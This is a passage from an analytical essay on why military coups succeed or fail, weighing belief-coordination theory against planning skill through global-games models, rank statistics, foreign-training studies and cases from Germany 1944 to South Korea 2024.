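Economists resolve this with global games, in which each person has slightly different private information about the situation. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) applies the method to coups. In its model, a coup succeeds if the share of potential participants who join is at least as large as the regime's strength, θ. If θ is zero or less, the regime falls even if nobody joins, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everyone does. In between, the outcome depends on how many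 people join. Each person receives only a private, imperfect signal of θ.

The private signals remove the ambiguity step by step. An officer whose signal suggests that the regime is about to collapse joins regardless of what he expects others to do. An officer with a slightly less extreme signal knows that some of his colleagues probably received the more extreme one, so he joins too. The same reasoning applies in reverse, starting with officers who think that the regime is invulnerable and stay loyal whatever others do. Together, these steps lead to a single cutoff, and officers join if their signals are below it and stay loyal if they are above it.

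With very accurate signals, the cutoff is easy to calculate. An officer right at the cutoff does not know whether his colleagues' signals are higher or lower than his, so he treats every share of joiners from none to all as equally likely. If the coup needs a share θ, he puts its chance of success at 1 − θ. He is undecided when this equals his threshold. With the earlier payoffs,

1 − θ = 7/12, so θ = 5/12.

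A coup that needs 40 per cent of officers therefore succeeds and one that needs 45 per cent fails, although both would succeed if every officer joined. In Baker and colleagues' version, staying loyal has no cost or reward, so m and r are zero. The officer's threshold then rises to 75 per cent, so only coups that need at most 25 per cent of officers succeed. In this example, officers' fear of having sided with a fallen government greatly increases the number of regimes that a coup could overthrow.

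Global games bring Singh's theory closer to Luttwak's. Belief still decides what each officer does, but it depends on evidence of the regime's real strength, so a plotter who could weaken the regime would also change the belief. An officer who sees a public event such as a large protest learns about the regime and also learns that every other officer has seen it. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, show that elites therefore react more strongly to a protest than the information in it alone would justify. Their data fit this explanation, since protests increase the risk of a coup more in countries with free media, where more people can be sure that others know about them.

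Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, notes that a heavy police presence may make people think the leader fears collapse, which would encourage his opponents.

The evidence that real coups follow this model is limited. Baker and colleagues fitted it to Cline Center data for 1950 to 2021, covering 839 country-years with a coup attempt. They treated attempts with broad popular involvement as strong and conspiratorial ones as weak. Of the 82 strong attempts, 71 succeeded, compared with 305 of the 559 in between and none of the 198 weak ones. The result for weak attempts probably means little, because the Cline Center's conspiracies are plots that never became attempts, so most of the 198 may have failed by definition. The result for strong attempts is more informative, but crowds may also join a coup because it is already winning.

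Baker and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if potential participants had had more reliable information. The number of successful coups hardly changed, rising from 173 to 173.4 on average. The main effect was to reduce the number of mistakes in which many people joined an attempt that then failed, from three to about one. This does not count against Singh, because the simulation made everyone's information more accurate, whereas making a fact usually involves making people's information less accurate.

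The laboratory studies that Baker and colleagues cite give global games only limited support. People often seem to think just a few steps ahead about what others will do. A broadcast might still work on such people, because an officer who hears it and expects his colleagues to act on it need not think about what everyone knows that everyone knows.

### Germany in 1944 and Japan in 1936

Orbach accepts that belief matters in coups, but thinks Singh's evidence is too narrow and that Singh underrates ideology and civilians. The statistics start in 1950, so they omit many coups in interwar Europe, China and Japan and overrepresent Africa and Latin America. They also stop in 2000, before smartphones, which probably matters more for understanding present-day coups than the missing 1930s. A more serious problem is that seven of the eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Officers in an army with deep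 ethnic or political divisions might fear the other side's victory more than they fear a fight, and Singh's cases offer little evidence about such armies.

The German conspiracy of 20 July 1944 fits Singh's theory in several ways. In the early afternoon, when nobody in Berlin could be sure whether Hitler was alive, the plotters swayed many officers by claiming that the whole army was with them. But they failed to take the radio stations. Later that afternoon the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on the radio that Hitler had survived, and even some of the conspiracy's supporters began to desert it.

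Orbach argues that the news had this effect only because of ideology, since the belief that soldiers would not rebel while Hitler lived rested on their devotion to him. Another dictator might have survived a bomb and still lost power, especially if he was losing a war. Singh could reply that this was a belief about what other people would do, so ideology worked by shaping expectations. That reply is consistent with his theory but weakens his claim that ideology does not matter, since nobody could have predicted the officers' expectations without knowing about the soldiers' ideology.

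Ideology can also affect officers directly. In the earlier formula, an officer who finds a coup repugnant may lose by joining it even if it succeeds, which makes g negative. If g is −5 and m is 3, joining a successful coup is worse for him than being punished for opposing it, so he won't join however likely he thinks it is to succeed. An army with many such officers will not follow the expected winner. It is unclear how many the German army had in 1944, and Orbach puts more weight on what officers thought ordinary soldiers would accept.

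Japan's attempted coup of 26 February 1936 is harder for Singh's account to explain. Lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, assassinated several political and military leaders and occupied a large area. The army's senior leadership was split, and in the first few hours the generals who sympathised with the rebels were better placed than those who opposed them. According to Orbach, some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win and were considering joining them.

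Emperor Hirohito then ordered the army to put down the revolt and told his generals that if they did not, he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. The rebels regarded his authority as divine and had claimed to be saving him from treacherous advisers, so even their supporters could not defy him openly. The army still took three days to end the revolt because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

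The end of the revolt looks much like what Singh would predict. Every officer knew from the emperor's order what the others would do, and neither side wanted to fight. But the order worked only because officers shared a belief in his right to give it, and a rebel broadcast claiming victory could hardly have countered it. The order also came from outside the army. Singh allows for civilians who have strong influence over officers, so the emperor's role does not contradict his theory outright. But this exception could be large in any country where officers recognise a monarch, a party or a religious leader as a higher authority.

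Singh found that plotters gave little thought to ordinary civilians and that most coups ended before civilians could mobilise. He also found that coups were no more likely to succeed in countries where slow growth suggested an unpopular government. Baker and colleagues also found no clear link between growth and a regime's ability to withstand an attempt, but growth is a crude measure of public opinion.

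Boleslavsky and colleagues use a global game to show when the public could matter. In their model, citizens learn about a coup and decide whether to protest in favour of the deposed ruler. They differ in what protesting would cost them, and this cost is what each of them knows privately. When their costs are nearly identical, a protest reverses the coup if

cost of protesting < (1 − share of citizens needed) × expected benefit.

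If a successful protest needs 30 per cent of citizens, for example, the cost of taking part must be less than 70 per cent of the benefit. Partly free media can protect a ruler, because people who have heard good things about him may come to his aid. The Soviet public learned of Nikita Khrushchev's removal in 1964 only after his rivals had taken control. In Venezuela in 2002, by contrast, mass protests helped President Chávez regain power after the military had forced him out. Officers may still decide most coups, but such reversals show that they sometimes have to consider what a crowd will do.

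### The planning side's reply

A defender of the planning view can accept most of what Singh says about officers and still argue that planning decides the outcome, because someone has to convince officers that the coup will succeed. Officers compare a claim of victory with what they can see and hear. If the president is still on television or army headquarters is still issuing orders, they have good reason to doubt the claim. The plotters therefore need the right people to speak at the right moment, and they need events that support what those people say. Military planners are trained to solve such problems of timing and coordination.

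Several of the failures already described look like planning failures from this point of view. Chávez's message in 1992 was garbled, and his opponent could still broadcast. The German conspirators did not take the radio stations. RUSI's *A Coup to End Coups in Turkey?* similarly blamed the later defeat of the Turkish plotters partly on their lack of a communications strategy. Orbach also expects the need for planning to grow. Plotters in a modern country cannot silence every channel, so he thinks they will have to win allies in the media while still preparing the coup.

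Granovetter's example strengthens the reply, because if one hesitant commander can reduce the number of rebels from ten to one, identifying him and winning him over in advance could help the plotters more than many extra troops. Singh's theory implies that this kind of preparation matters more and skill in combat matters less.

Some of what makes a claim credible cannot be planned. A skilled adviser could have given the plotters in Venezuela a clearer message, but not a famous general to deliver it. Orbach thinks that even if the German plotters had held the radio stations, isolating Hitler for long enough would have been extremely difficult. Prominent backers are not sufficient either, since the 1991 Soviet attempt failed although the country's top military officers supported it.

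## Do coups succeed because of the plan or because of who launches them?

Senior officers who attempt coups succeed far more often than majors or captains do. Singh attributes this to a general's greater power to convince other officers that he has won. But a general also has a planning staff and decades of experience, so better planning could also explain the pattern. Because statistics on rank can't separate these explanations, it helps to look at cases in which plotters had either planning skill or high position but not both, as in the Soviet Union, South Korea, Equatorial Guinea and Turkey.

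### Success rates by rank

Singh sorts coup attempts by the rank of their leaders. Generals usually lead attempts from the top. Majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead those from the middle, and captains, lieutenants and enlisted soldiers lead those from the bottom. He placed 197 of his 471 attempts in the middle and bottom groups. According to Orbach's summary, Singh found that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders hold higher ranks. Sutton says Singh's statistics account for lasting differences between countries (fixed effects), so the pattern probably does not arise just because generals tend to lead coups in countries with weak governments.

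*Coup agency and prospects for democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) divides 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 by who led them. The leaders of 191 coups "from above" belonged to the political elite as defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of a service or members of a ruling junta. The other 286 were coups "from below", led by officers with no share in political power. Coups from above succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time and coups from below 29 per cent, so the odds of success were about eight times as high for elite leaders. These are raw rates. The study controls for national income, regime type and the leader's time in office only in its models of what happens to the regime afterwards.

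Plotters' military rank often doesn't match their political position. A general, Naguib, took part in Egypt's 1952 coup, but Colonel Nasser led it from outside the political elite, so Albrecht and colleagues count it as a coup from below. When Nasser pushed Naguib aside in 1954, he was still a colonel but sat in the ruling junta, so they count that as a coup from above. Of the 381 attempts they could compare with De Bruin's data on rank, 49 were coups from below with a general among the plotters, and 40 were coups from above without one.

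Rank also means different things in different armies. Many developing countries have promoted so many officers that a general may have little influence. In *Coup leaders*, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) built a dataset on the leaders of 474 coups, partly to account for such differences between armies and periods. They found that high-ranking officers were the largest group of leaders. This is compatible with most coups coming from below, since many senior officers have no part in government.

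Who launches coups also accounts for most of the small differences in success rates between regions. The first three columns of figures in the table below come from Albrecht and colleagues. The last shows how many attempts would have succeeded if coups from above and from below had each succeeded at their worldwide rate.

| Region | Attempts | From below | Successes | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
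| Sub-Saharan Africa | 181 | 119 | 83 | 82 |
| Americas | 142 | 82 | 71 | 70 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Asia | 62 | 28 | 35 | 34 |
| Europe | 15 | 9 | 4 | 7 |

In every region except Europe, which had few attempts, the number of successful coups expected from who launched them is within two of the actual number. Asia's larger share of coups from above is enough to explain its slightly higher success rate. If planning skill varied between regions and decided many coups, the gaps between expected and actual successes might be larger. But well-trained plotters usually face well-trained loyalists, so their skills could cancel out.

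### Why senior officers might do better

*Revolutions and the Military* (Koehler and Albrecht 2019) attributes senior officers' advantage mainly to what Singh calls soft power. Senior officers know more about the mood of the army, the loyalties of civilian politicians and the wishes of foreign governments. They can also speak to one another across units and directly to the leader. Junior officers directly command soldiers and weapons but depend on surprise.

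Senior officers also have innocent reasons to meet. During a mass uprising they may spend days together in a crisis room, where they can find out who would support a coup without arranging suspicious meetings. In Egypt in 2011, such conversations in the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces helped bring down President Mubarak. The generals agreed among themselves and then simply announced their decision on national television.

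Koehler and Albrecht also say that a coup takes careful planning and organisation, even against a leader weakened by protests. But the preparation they describe, following the political scientist Barbara Geddes, is mostly consulting other officers, waiting until nearly all agree and bargaining over who will hold power. This suggests allies are scarcer than planning skill.

A general's authority can replace some of the planning that a major would need. He can order units to move without telling them why, so fewer people have to know about the plot. Matthews found that attempts led by generals were more likely to succeed even after he controlled for whether the leader was captured. Their advantage therefore doesn't come only from being better at capturing the leader, though skill could still explain part of the rest.

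Planning could explain a gap in success rates this large. In the earlier example of a coup with eight independent steps, an overall success rate of 29 per cent requires each step to work about 86 per cent of the time, and a rate of 76.4 per cent requires each to work about 97 per cent of the time. A good staff would have to reduce the failure rate of each step from about 14 to 3 per cent, which is demanding but possible if the failures come from poor timing or muddled orders. It is much less plausible if they come from other units refusing to cooperate.

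Part of the gap may be a selection effect. Senior officers have more to lose and better information, so they may launch only the more promising plots. Suppose the chances of success of all possible plots are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Officers who launched only those with a chance above 53 per cent would succeed about 76 per cent of the time, without being any better at coups. But selectiveness alone could not explain the 29 per cent success rate of coups from below, because under the same assumption, officers who launched every plot would still succeed half the time. Either plotters from below badly misjudge their chances and pick the wrong plots, or they face worse odds.

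Coups during mass uprisings show how strong selection might be. Koehler and Albrecht identified 77 uprisings between 1945 and 2014 that threatened a non-democratic regime. Officers attempted a coup in 22 of them, and all 22 succeeded. At the 76.4 per cent success rate typical of coups from above, the probability of 22 successes in a row would be about 0.3 per cent. Something other than the plotters' position must have helped, most likely the weakness of the regime and the officers' willingness to wait. Koehler and Albrecht note that officers often prefer sitting out an uprising to launching an ill-prepared coup. However, they define a coup as a takeover of power, so they may have left out some failures.

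### A comparison that would separate planning from position

An ideal study would compare plotters who held similar positions but had plans of different quality. Researchers could measure position by the number of troops near the capital that the leaders had authority to move. Experienced officers who did not know how each coup ended could then grade the plotters' written orders. Planning would matter if plotters in similar positions succeeded more often with better plans. If the grades made no difference, the generals' advantage would have to come from something other than better planning.

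Another approach would be to compare coups that the same person led from different posts. Nasser had roughly the same skills in 1954 as in 1952, but he had gained a seat in the junta. Both of his coups succeeded, so we can learn little from them about the effect of that change. A large set of similar pairs would be more useful but hard to assemble, because an officer whose first coup fails seldom gets to try again from a higher post.

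There may also be too few coups to detect a moderate effect. Suppose coups from below succeed 29 per cent of the time without a good plan and 40 per cent of the time with one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need about 290 attempts with good plans and 290 without. There were only 286 coups from below between 1950 and 2017, so even a study with perfect records could miss an improvement of this size.

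Unlike these statistics, individual cases show the order in which things went wrong. When one part of a coup fails, others usually follow. A weak broadcast may persuade officers to stay loyal, but it may also be weak because the officers who should have appeared in it had already backed out.

### The Soviet Union in 1991

On 18 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, and the next morning they announced a state of emergency. The group included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence and interior ministers and the head of the KGB, the security service. Few plotters have controlled more of a state. They also held the leader, and in Matthews's data about five in six coup attempts that do so succeed.

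The plotters did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, then a Soviet republic. A KGB unit was near his country house on the first morning but received no order to seize him. Yeltsin reached the Russian parliament building in Moscow and organised resistance from there. According to Orbach, Singh argues that Yeltsin's side won through a misinformation campaign that portrayed the plotters as feeble old men whom soldiers were deserting in large numbers. Although the plotters had far more force, they became almost certain that their troops would disobey them. They cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

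The plan for the August 1991 Soviet coup failed before people stopped believing the coup would succeed, because the plotters left Yeltsin free to campaign against it. This was hardly due to a shortage of expertise. The plotters were in charge of the KGB and the Soviet general staff, which employed some of the most experienced planners in the world. The plotters seem to have expected Yeltsin and everyone else to give way to the people who held the top posts. A planner could have warned them about Yeltsin, but someone senior still had to be willing to order his arrest.

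The case supports Singh on what happened next. If coups were battles, the side with the tanks should have won, which is why The Strategy Bridge describes this as a least-likely case for his theory. It is less clear whether the plotters were right to doubt their troops. Members of the KGB unit chosen to storm the parliament later said that they would have refused, but the coup had failed by then and they had good reason to claim this. The plotters lost either because they wrongly expected their troops to disobey or because the troops really would have disobeyed.

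Yeltsin's freedom mattered partly because he had won an election two months earlier and could give orders in Russia's name, so officers who disliked the coup had another authority to obey. With two governments claiming the same capital, the plotters' titles gave them less authority than they appeared to.

### South Korea in 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. This was a self-coup, but it is a useful comparison because Yoon had full formal command. The constitution made him commander-in-chief, and his defence minister and several senior generals passed on his orders.

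Soldiers and police went to the National Assembly, which has the power to end martial law by a majority vote. Many lawmakers got in anyway, some by climbing the fence. At about one in the morning, all 190 present voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It found that he had told the commander of the special forces to have lawmakers dragged out of the assembly building before they could vote. It also said the assembly could act so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. One colonel in the army command that defends the capital said he held up clearance for the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. Another colonel in that command said he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge that led to the assembly.

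Investigators and judges have disagreed about how long Yoon had been preparing. A special prosecutor, Cho Eun-suk, concluded in December 2025 that the preparations had begun before October 2023. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. It did not accept Cho's timeline and placed Yoon's decision only days before the declaration. The court counted in his favour that he did not appear to have planned very carefully and that most of his plans had failed.

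The planning was poor on either account. A competent operations officer would have arranged the helicopters' clearance in advance, although this would have meant telling at least one more person. Yoon had a whole defence ministry but could not use most of it without risking a leak. He largely kept the plan secret, and many of his own ministers learned of the declaration only that evening. But this also meant that some of the officers involved heard about the operation only when they had to carry it out.

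The plan failed first, when the helicopters were delayed. How much the delay mattered depends on what the soldiers would have done with the extra time. The assembly needed 151 of its 300 members to end martial law. If troops had closed the building earlier, they might have kept enough lawmakers out without having to lay hands on anyone. Of the four cases, this one offers the best argument that a better plan would have changed the outcome, at least for that night. But the lawmakers might have met somewhere else, and the colonels' behaviour suggests that obedience would have weakened further as the orders became more extreme.

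The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* argues that relatively weak and apolitical armies tend to assist self-coups, while powerful and politicised ones stage their own. This is because a neglected army has more to gain from a president's favour. Tunisia's long-marginalised armed forces, for example, regarded even one ministerial post as a major win. South Korea's army is hard to classify because it has stayed out of politics for decades but is large and well funded. Its most senior commanders mostly complied while some of the colonels below them stalled, so a theory that treats the army as one actor would miss this split.

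### Equatorial Guinea in 2004

The plot against President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea comes closest to showing what plotters can do with expertise but no official position. Its organiser, Simon Mann, was a former British special-forces officer who had worked with private military companies in African wars. He recruited dozens of experienced soldiers, many of them veterans of South Africa's old special units. Nick du Toit, a former South African special-forces officer, went ahead to the capital, Malabo, with a small party. The plotters apparently meant to install Severo Moto, an opposition leader living in exile in Spain.

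On 7 March 2004, Zimbabwean authorities arrested Mann and more than sixty other men at Harare airport, where the group had arranged to collect weapons for the flight to Malabo. Equatorial Guinea arrested du Toit's group soon afterwards. Nobody had yet tried to seize anything in Malabo, so this remained a plot. Even if the plane had arrived, the main datasets would not have included the attack, because the attackers came from outside the state. Singh's definition, which Anderson quotes, explicitly excludes mercenary attacks. The datasets therefore omit the kind of plotter with the most skill and the least position within the state.

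The plotters first failed to keep the plan secret. The British government later acknowledged that it had received a report about the plot in late January, more than a month before the arrests, and South African intelligence reportedly warned Zimbabwe. Mann testified at his 2008 trial in Malabo that South Africa and Spain had approved of the plot, but both governments denied involvement.

The plotters' lack of position made secrecy much harder. The commander of a presidential guard already has soldiers, weapons and a reason to be near the palace. Mann had to find investors, recruit men, charter aircraft and buy arms in several countries, and many of the people involved could give him away. If each person who knows of a plot has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the plot stays secret 90 per cent of the time with ten people and 37 per cent of the time with a hundred.

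Critics can reasonably blame the planning too, because collecting weapons in Zimbabwe put the plotters' whole force at the mercy of a government that could gain from arresting them. But any other route would also have needed a supplier, a runway and officials who asked no questions. A better planner might have arranged things so that fewer people had to know, but could not have given Mann the advantages an officer of the guard starts with.

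Even after a successful landing, Mann's men would have needed the army and the civil service to accept Moto, who had no troops of his own in the country. Professional soldiers might have overpowered the palace guards, but their skill would have done little to persuade officers elsewhere that a government installed by foreigners would last. The plane never left Harare, so there is no evidence of how those officers would have reacted.

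### Turkey in 2016

The Turkish officers who rebelled on 15 July 2016 included generals and could use tanks, helicopters and fighter jets. But the head of the armed forces, Hulusi Akar, refused to support them even after they had taken him prisoner. President Erdoğan had left his holiday hotel by the time soldiers came for him. He addressed the country through a video call on the television channel CNN Türk, and crowds went out to confront the soldiers. According to Orbach, this civilian resistance and the opposition parties' rejection of the coup played a large part in its defeat.

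The rebels had seized a major television station and broadcast a statement from it. Orbach writes that this was what Singh would have recommended, and that it failed because no single broadcast can create the impression of victory in a country with so many channels. Singh, speaking to On the Media about a week after the attempt, thought the rebels had done it badly. A newsreader had read the statement, which named no leader, and the rebels had shut down CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had used it. The Strategy Bridge lists CNN Türk among the outlets that soldiers took over, and treats the case as evidence that controlling the media is not enough. Both descriptions of the channel are accurate, but the timing supports Singh's view, because the rebels did not control the channel when it mattered most.

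Singh's book stressed the content of the message two years before the Turkish attempt, which makes his theory somewhat easier to disprove than one that could explain any failure by the details of a broadcast. The evidence against it would be stronger if a well-known general had appeared in person, every channel had gone silent and most officers had still stayed loyal, but that did not happen in Turkey.

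The plot had already leaked that afternoon, when an army officer warned the intelligence service that something was about to happen, and the high command banned military flights. The plotters had intended to begin at three in the morning but moved the start to the evening, before some of their units were ready and while most of the country was still awake. This change may partly explain both the failure to catch Erdoğan and the weak broadcast. Opposition politicians have asked why the warning did not stop the coup, and parts of the official account remain in dispute.

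The improvised start makes it hard to judge the original plan. If the coup had begun at three in the morning as planned, Erdoğan would probably have had fewer viewers and crowds would have taken longer to gather. But the plotters would still have faced a hostile high command. The commander of the First Army, based in Istanbul, publicly opposed them during the night, which showed other officers that the armed forces were not united behind the coup.

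Turkey's history suggests that the commanders' position mattered a great deal. In 1980 the head of the armed forces, Kenan Evren, took power through the normal chain of command and met almost no resistance. According to Singh, all of Turkey's earlier coups were bloodless or nearly so, whereas in 2016 the rebels attacked targets in Ankara from the air. He regards violence as a sign that plotters are in a weak position and are using force to compensate. It is not a very precise sign, because *Will there be blood* (De Bruin 2019) reports that just under half of all coup attempts involve deaths. The comparison with 1980 is also rough, since by 2016 Turkey had mobile phones, private television and a president with a large popular following.

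### How hindsight makes plans look bad

Most plans look poor after they fail, including these four. Good Authority's reviewer joked that after every future failed coup she would wonder why the plotters had not read Singh's book. Serious analysts can reason in much the same way, searching after a coup fails for the rule that the plotters broke. They usually find one because no operation follows every rule.

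Successful plotters also break rules. In March 2012, a mutiny at a barracks in Mali turned into a coup within hours, led by a captain, and President Touré escaped from the palace. Analysts could have blamed a defeat on the leader's low rank, the lack of preparation and the failure to capture the president, but these faults attracted less attention because the coup succeeded.

The evidence can be badly distorted if historians mention plotters' mistakes more often when a coup fails. Suppose plotters leave a rival free to broadcast in 40 per cent of failed coups and 30 per cent of successful ones. If historians mention the mistake in nine out of ten failures where it occurred but only two out of ten successes, it will appear in 36 per cent of accounts of failed coups and 6 per cent of accounts of successful ones. The mistake will then seem six times as common in failures, when it is only a third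 more common.

Obedience also affects how good a plan looks afterwards. If the South Korean colonels had followed their orders promptly, people might now describe the same hurried plan as bold and well timed. The Strategy Bridge similarly argues that plotters may get access to the media and broadcast a convincing message because the army or the public already regards the government as illegitimate. A smooth operation could likewise result from wide support rather than good staff work.

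It is fairer to judge a plan by whether a capable officer would have objected to it at the time, given what the plotters knew. By that standard, leaving Yeltsin free and sending helicopters without clearance were both mistakes. Starting early in Turkey probably was not, because the intelligence service had been warned, and if the plotters had waited until three in the morning, they might well have been arrested first.

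## Does better military training lead to more coups?

One test of whether planning skill is a binding constraint is whether coup attempts or successes rise with it. Foreign training programmes offer a way to apply this test, because they add skill to some armies and not to others. Comparing these armies comes closer to showing how the same officers would have done with more skill, which single cases cannot show, although officers also gain other things from training.

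### Coups in countries with American training

Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, studied 189 countries from 1970 to 2009 and asked whether a country that received American training in one year had a military-backed coup attempt in the next. They focused on International Military Education and Training (IMET), a US programme that pays for foreign officers to take courses lasting from a few weeks to a year. In some models, they also included a counterterrorism fellowship programme that began in 2002 and takes higher-ranking officers.

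The Nation's *The Pentagon Has a Small Coup Problem* gives raw counts of 165 coup attempts in 3,274 country-years with training (5.0 per cent) and 110 in 4,101 without it (2.7 per cent). At the lower rate, the countries with training would have had about 88 attempts.

Savage and Caverley then used logistic regression to control for other factors that could affect both training and coups, including national income and growth, democracy, the time since the last coup, the size of the army, spending per soldier, rival armed forces, civil war, and how often the country voted with the United States at the United Nations. With these held constant, training roughly doubled the yearly coup risk in an average country, from 1 to 2 per cent, as they explain in Trinity College Dublin's *Europe is training military forces in weak states* (2017). They got a similar result when they matched country-years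 with training to similar ones without it.

These figures show which countries received training, but not whether the plotters did. Of the 165 attempts, 72 succeeded in countries whose armed forces had received some training the year before. The Nation writes that American trainees carried out all 72, but some of those plotters may never have attended an American course.

### Did plotters in trained armies win more often?

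Savage and Caverley also linked training to successful coups. An increase in IMET spending raised the predicted chance of a successful coup in a given year by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly 150 per cent. Twice as many attempts would produce about twice as many successes even if trained plotters were no better at coups. If attempts double and successful coups increase by 150 per cent, the share of attempts that succeed rises by only a quarter.

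In the raw counts, too, most of the difference in successful coups between armies with and without training comes from the number of attempts. Where the army had received training, 44 per cent of attempts succeeded. Savage and Caverley write in *Training the Man on Horseback* (War on the Rocks, 2017) that trained militaries accounted for almost two-thirds of all successes, which implies about 39 successes in the other 110 attempts, or 35 per cent. A gap of nine points between groups of this size could easily arise by chance.

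Better skill could still be behind the extra attempts, because officers decide whether to launch a plot partly based on its chance of success. Suppose potential plots have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 60 per cent, and officers launch those above 40 per cent. They launch a third of their plots, and half of those succeed. If training then adds ten percentage points to every plot's chances, they launch half of their plots, but the success rate only rises to 55 per cent, because the additional attempts are ones that used to look too weak. A real gain in skill would therefore show up mostly as more attempts, but so would anything else that made officers bolder, which weakens the test.

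### What officers bring home besides skill

Training could encourage coups by improving officers' planning, giving them trusted contacts, raising their prestige, or making the army more powerful relative to the government. Savage and Caverley favour the last explanation, which partly includes the others. A ruler who receives money or equipment from a foreign donor can spend what he saves on a presidential guard or on buying off rivals. He cannot redirect an officer's knowledge and reputation, which Savage and Caverley call human capital, because they stay with the officer.

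Two comparisons support this. Other American military aid had no significant link to coups, and training had no link to coups that lacked military backing. Both results fit the idea that training strengthens soldiers in particular. But they do not show whether it does so through skill or prestige, since an officer brings both home and a ruler has trouble offsetting either.

American war colleges teach senior officers joint planning, and Savage and Caverley argue that where armies are unprofessional, a small gain in competence could make a coup worth the risk. But in War on the Rocks they put more weight on social capital, the network of prestige and trust that comes with training, which they compare to the soft power in Singh's theory. They also doubt that changing the curriculum would help much. If lessons in planning were the main cause, dropping them should help a good deal.

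Their best-known example is Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led Mali's 2012 coup. He had studied English in Texas and intelligence in Arizona, worked with marines in Virginia and taken the basic infantry officers' course in Georgia. Back in Mali he taught English, which made him popular with ordinary soldiers, and he wore a US Marine Corps badge on his uniform. He had plenty of tactical training but little opportunity to plan the coup, which began as a mutiny only hours earlier.

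Lieutenant Colonel Lamin Sanneh of the Gambia probably knew more about planning than Sanogo did, but he no longer had any soldiers under his command when he tried to overthrow the dictator Yahya Jammeh in 2014. Sanneh had taken a master's degree at the US National Defense University and then commanded Jammeh's personal security force, but he was later purged and fled to the United States. There he wrote a six-page strategy for the coup, full of terms from Pentagon doctrine such as "centers of gravity". He made the attempt with a small group of exiles, and it failed.

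Other cases suggest that training can help plotters by giving them contacts and making their punishment lighter if they fail. The four officers who began Guinea's 2008 coup had trained in Germany and used German to talk discreetly, according to Trinity College Dublin. In Thailand, 52 members of a faction led by US-trained officers attempted a coup in 1981. After it failed, they spent five weeks in detention, apologised at a ceremony and rejoined the army. Savage and Caverley think that governments hesitate to punish trained officers because they are hard to replace. In the earlier example of an officer deciding whether to join a coup, halving the loss from failure from 6 to 3 would lower the chance of success he needs from 58 to 44 per cent, even if the plan were no better.

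### Doubts about the link

Foreign training is so common among ambitious officers that many coup leaders would have it even if it had no effect. Seymour and McLauchlin make this point in *Does U.S. military training incubate coups in Africa?* (2020) about Mali's August 2020 coup, whose leaders had reportedly trained with American, German, French and Russian instructors. American programmes alone had about 2.4 million trainees between 1999 and 2016.

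Governments also don't hand out training at random. Seymour and McLauchlin argue that it tends to go to coup-prone countries like Mali, because donors hope it will improve relations between soldiers and civilians. Savage and Caverley reply that a recent coup is the best predictor of another, and that American policy is to cut training after a coup, so the riskiest countries should get less of it. They add that the United States sets a quota for each country and largely lets that country's government choose the trainees, so an army with more talented or ambitious officers does not get more places.

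These replies deal with the most obvious problems, but a government might ask for training because it expects trouble that the controls do not measure. Rulers' fear of coups could also hide a real effect of training. According to Cantin's (2022) introduction to *The Promises and Pitfalls of Foreign Military Training*, the political scientist Adam Scharpf finds that when governments decide how much training to request, they consider the risk that foreign-trained officers will be disloyal. Saddam Hussein accepted advanced weapons during Iraq's war with Iran but refused to send soldiers abroad to learn to use them. If the rulers most at risk of a coup keep their officers at home, the countries that accept training will tend to be safer to begin with.

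The most damaging evidence comes from *Tracking the rise of United States foreign military training* (McLauchlin, Seymour and Boulanger Martel, 2022). It covers 34 American programmes from 1999 to 2016 and finds that only IMET, a small part of the total, was linked to coups. The World's *Undemocratic shifts for state control* (2022) notes that even the regional centres for security studies, which teach officers of similar seniority, showed no such link. Savage and Caverley had instead expected a stronger effect in programmes that give less attention to respect for civilian control. They chose IMET as a hard test because it teaches such values.

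If military skill generally led to more coups, the effect should also have appeared in more than one training programme. But many of the other programmes last only a few days or train soldiers too junior to organise a coup, so they may not have taught much of the relevant skill. Coup attempts were also rare in this period, so a modest effect could go unnoticed.

Researchers disagree about IMET's effect on coups. A George Mason University dissertation, *Impact of Foreign Military Education and Training on Coups*, found no relationship between the programme and coup attempts from 1991 to 2012, whereas Savage and Caverley say the link they found holds both during and after the Cold War. Jordan has received an enormous amount of foreign training and has many of the usual risk factors, but has had no military coup attempt for half a century. The dissertation attributes this to the country's demographics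 and the royal court's skilful use of patronage. If that is right, Jordan's officers have the training for a coup but lack a reason to attempt one.

Seymour and McLauchlin cite other evidence against a link, including Renanah Miles Joyce's finding that American training in Africa reduced military involvement in politics on average. A later review, *Foreign Military Training and Coups d'État*, attributes the conflicting results partly to researchers' tendency to group different donors and political settings together. This evidence makes it hard to be confident that training in general causes coups, let alone that planning skill does.

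### What the courses taught

Counting trainees doesn't distinguish an English course from a course in military operations. Scharpf and Savage (2025), in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, separated courses by content. They used records of 22,000 course attendances at the School of the Americas, where the US Army had trained Latin American soldiers since 1946. The United States spread counterinsurgency training widely across the region after the Cuban Revolution, and Scharpf and Savage used this change to compare the effects of counterinsurgency training with those of training for conventional war.

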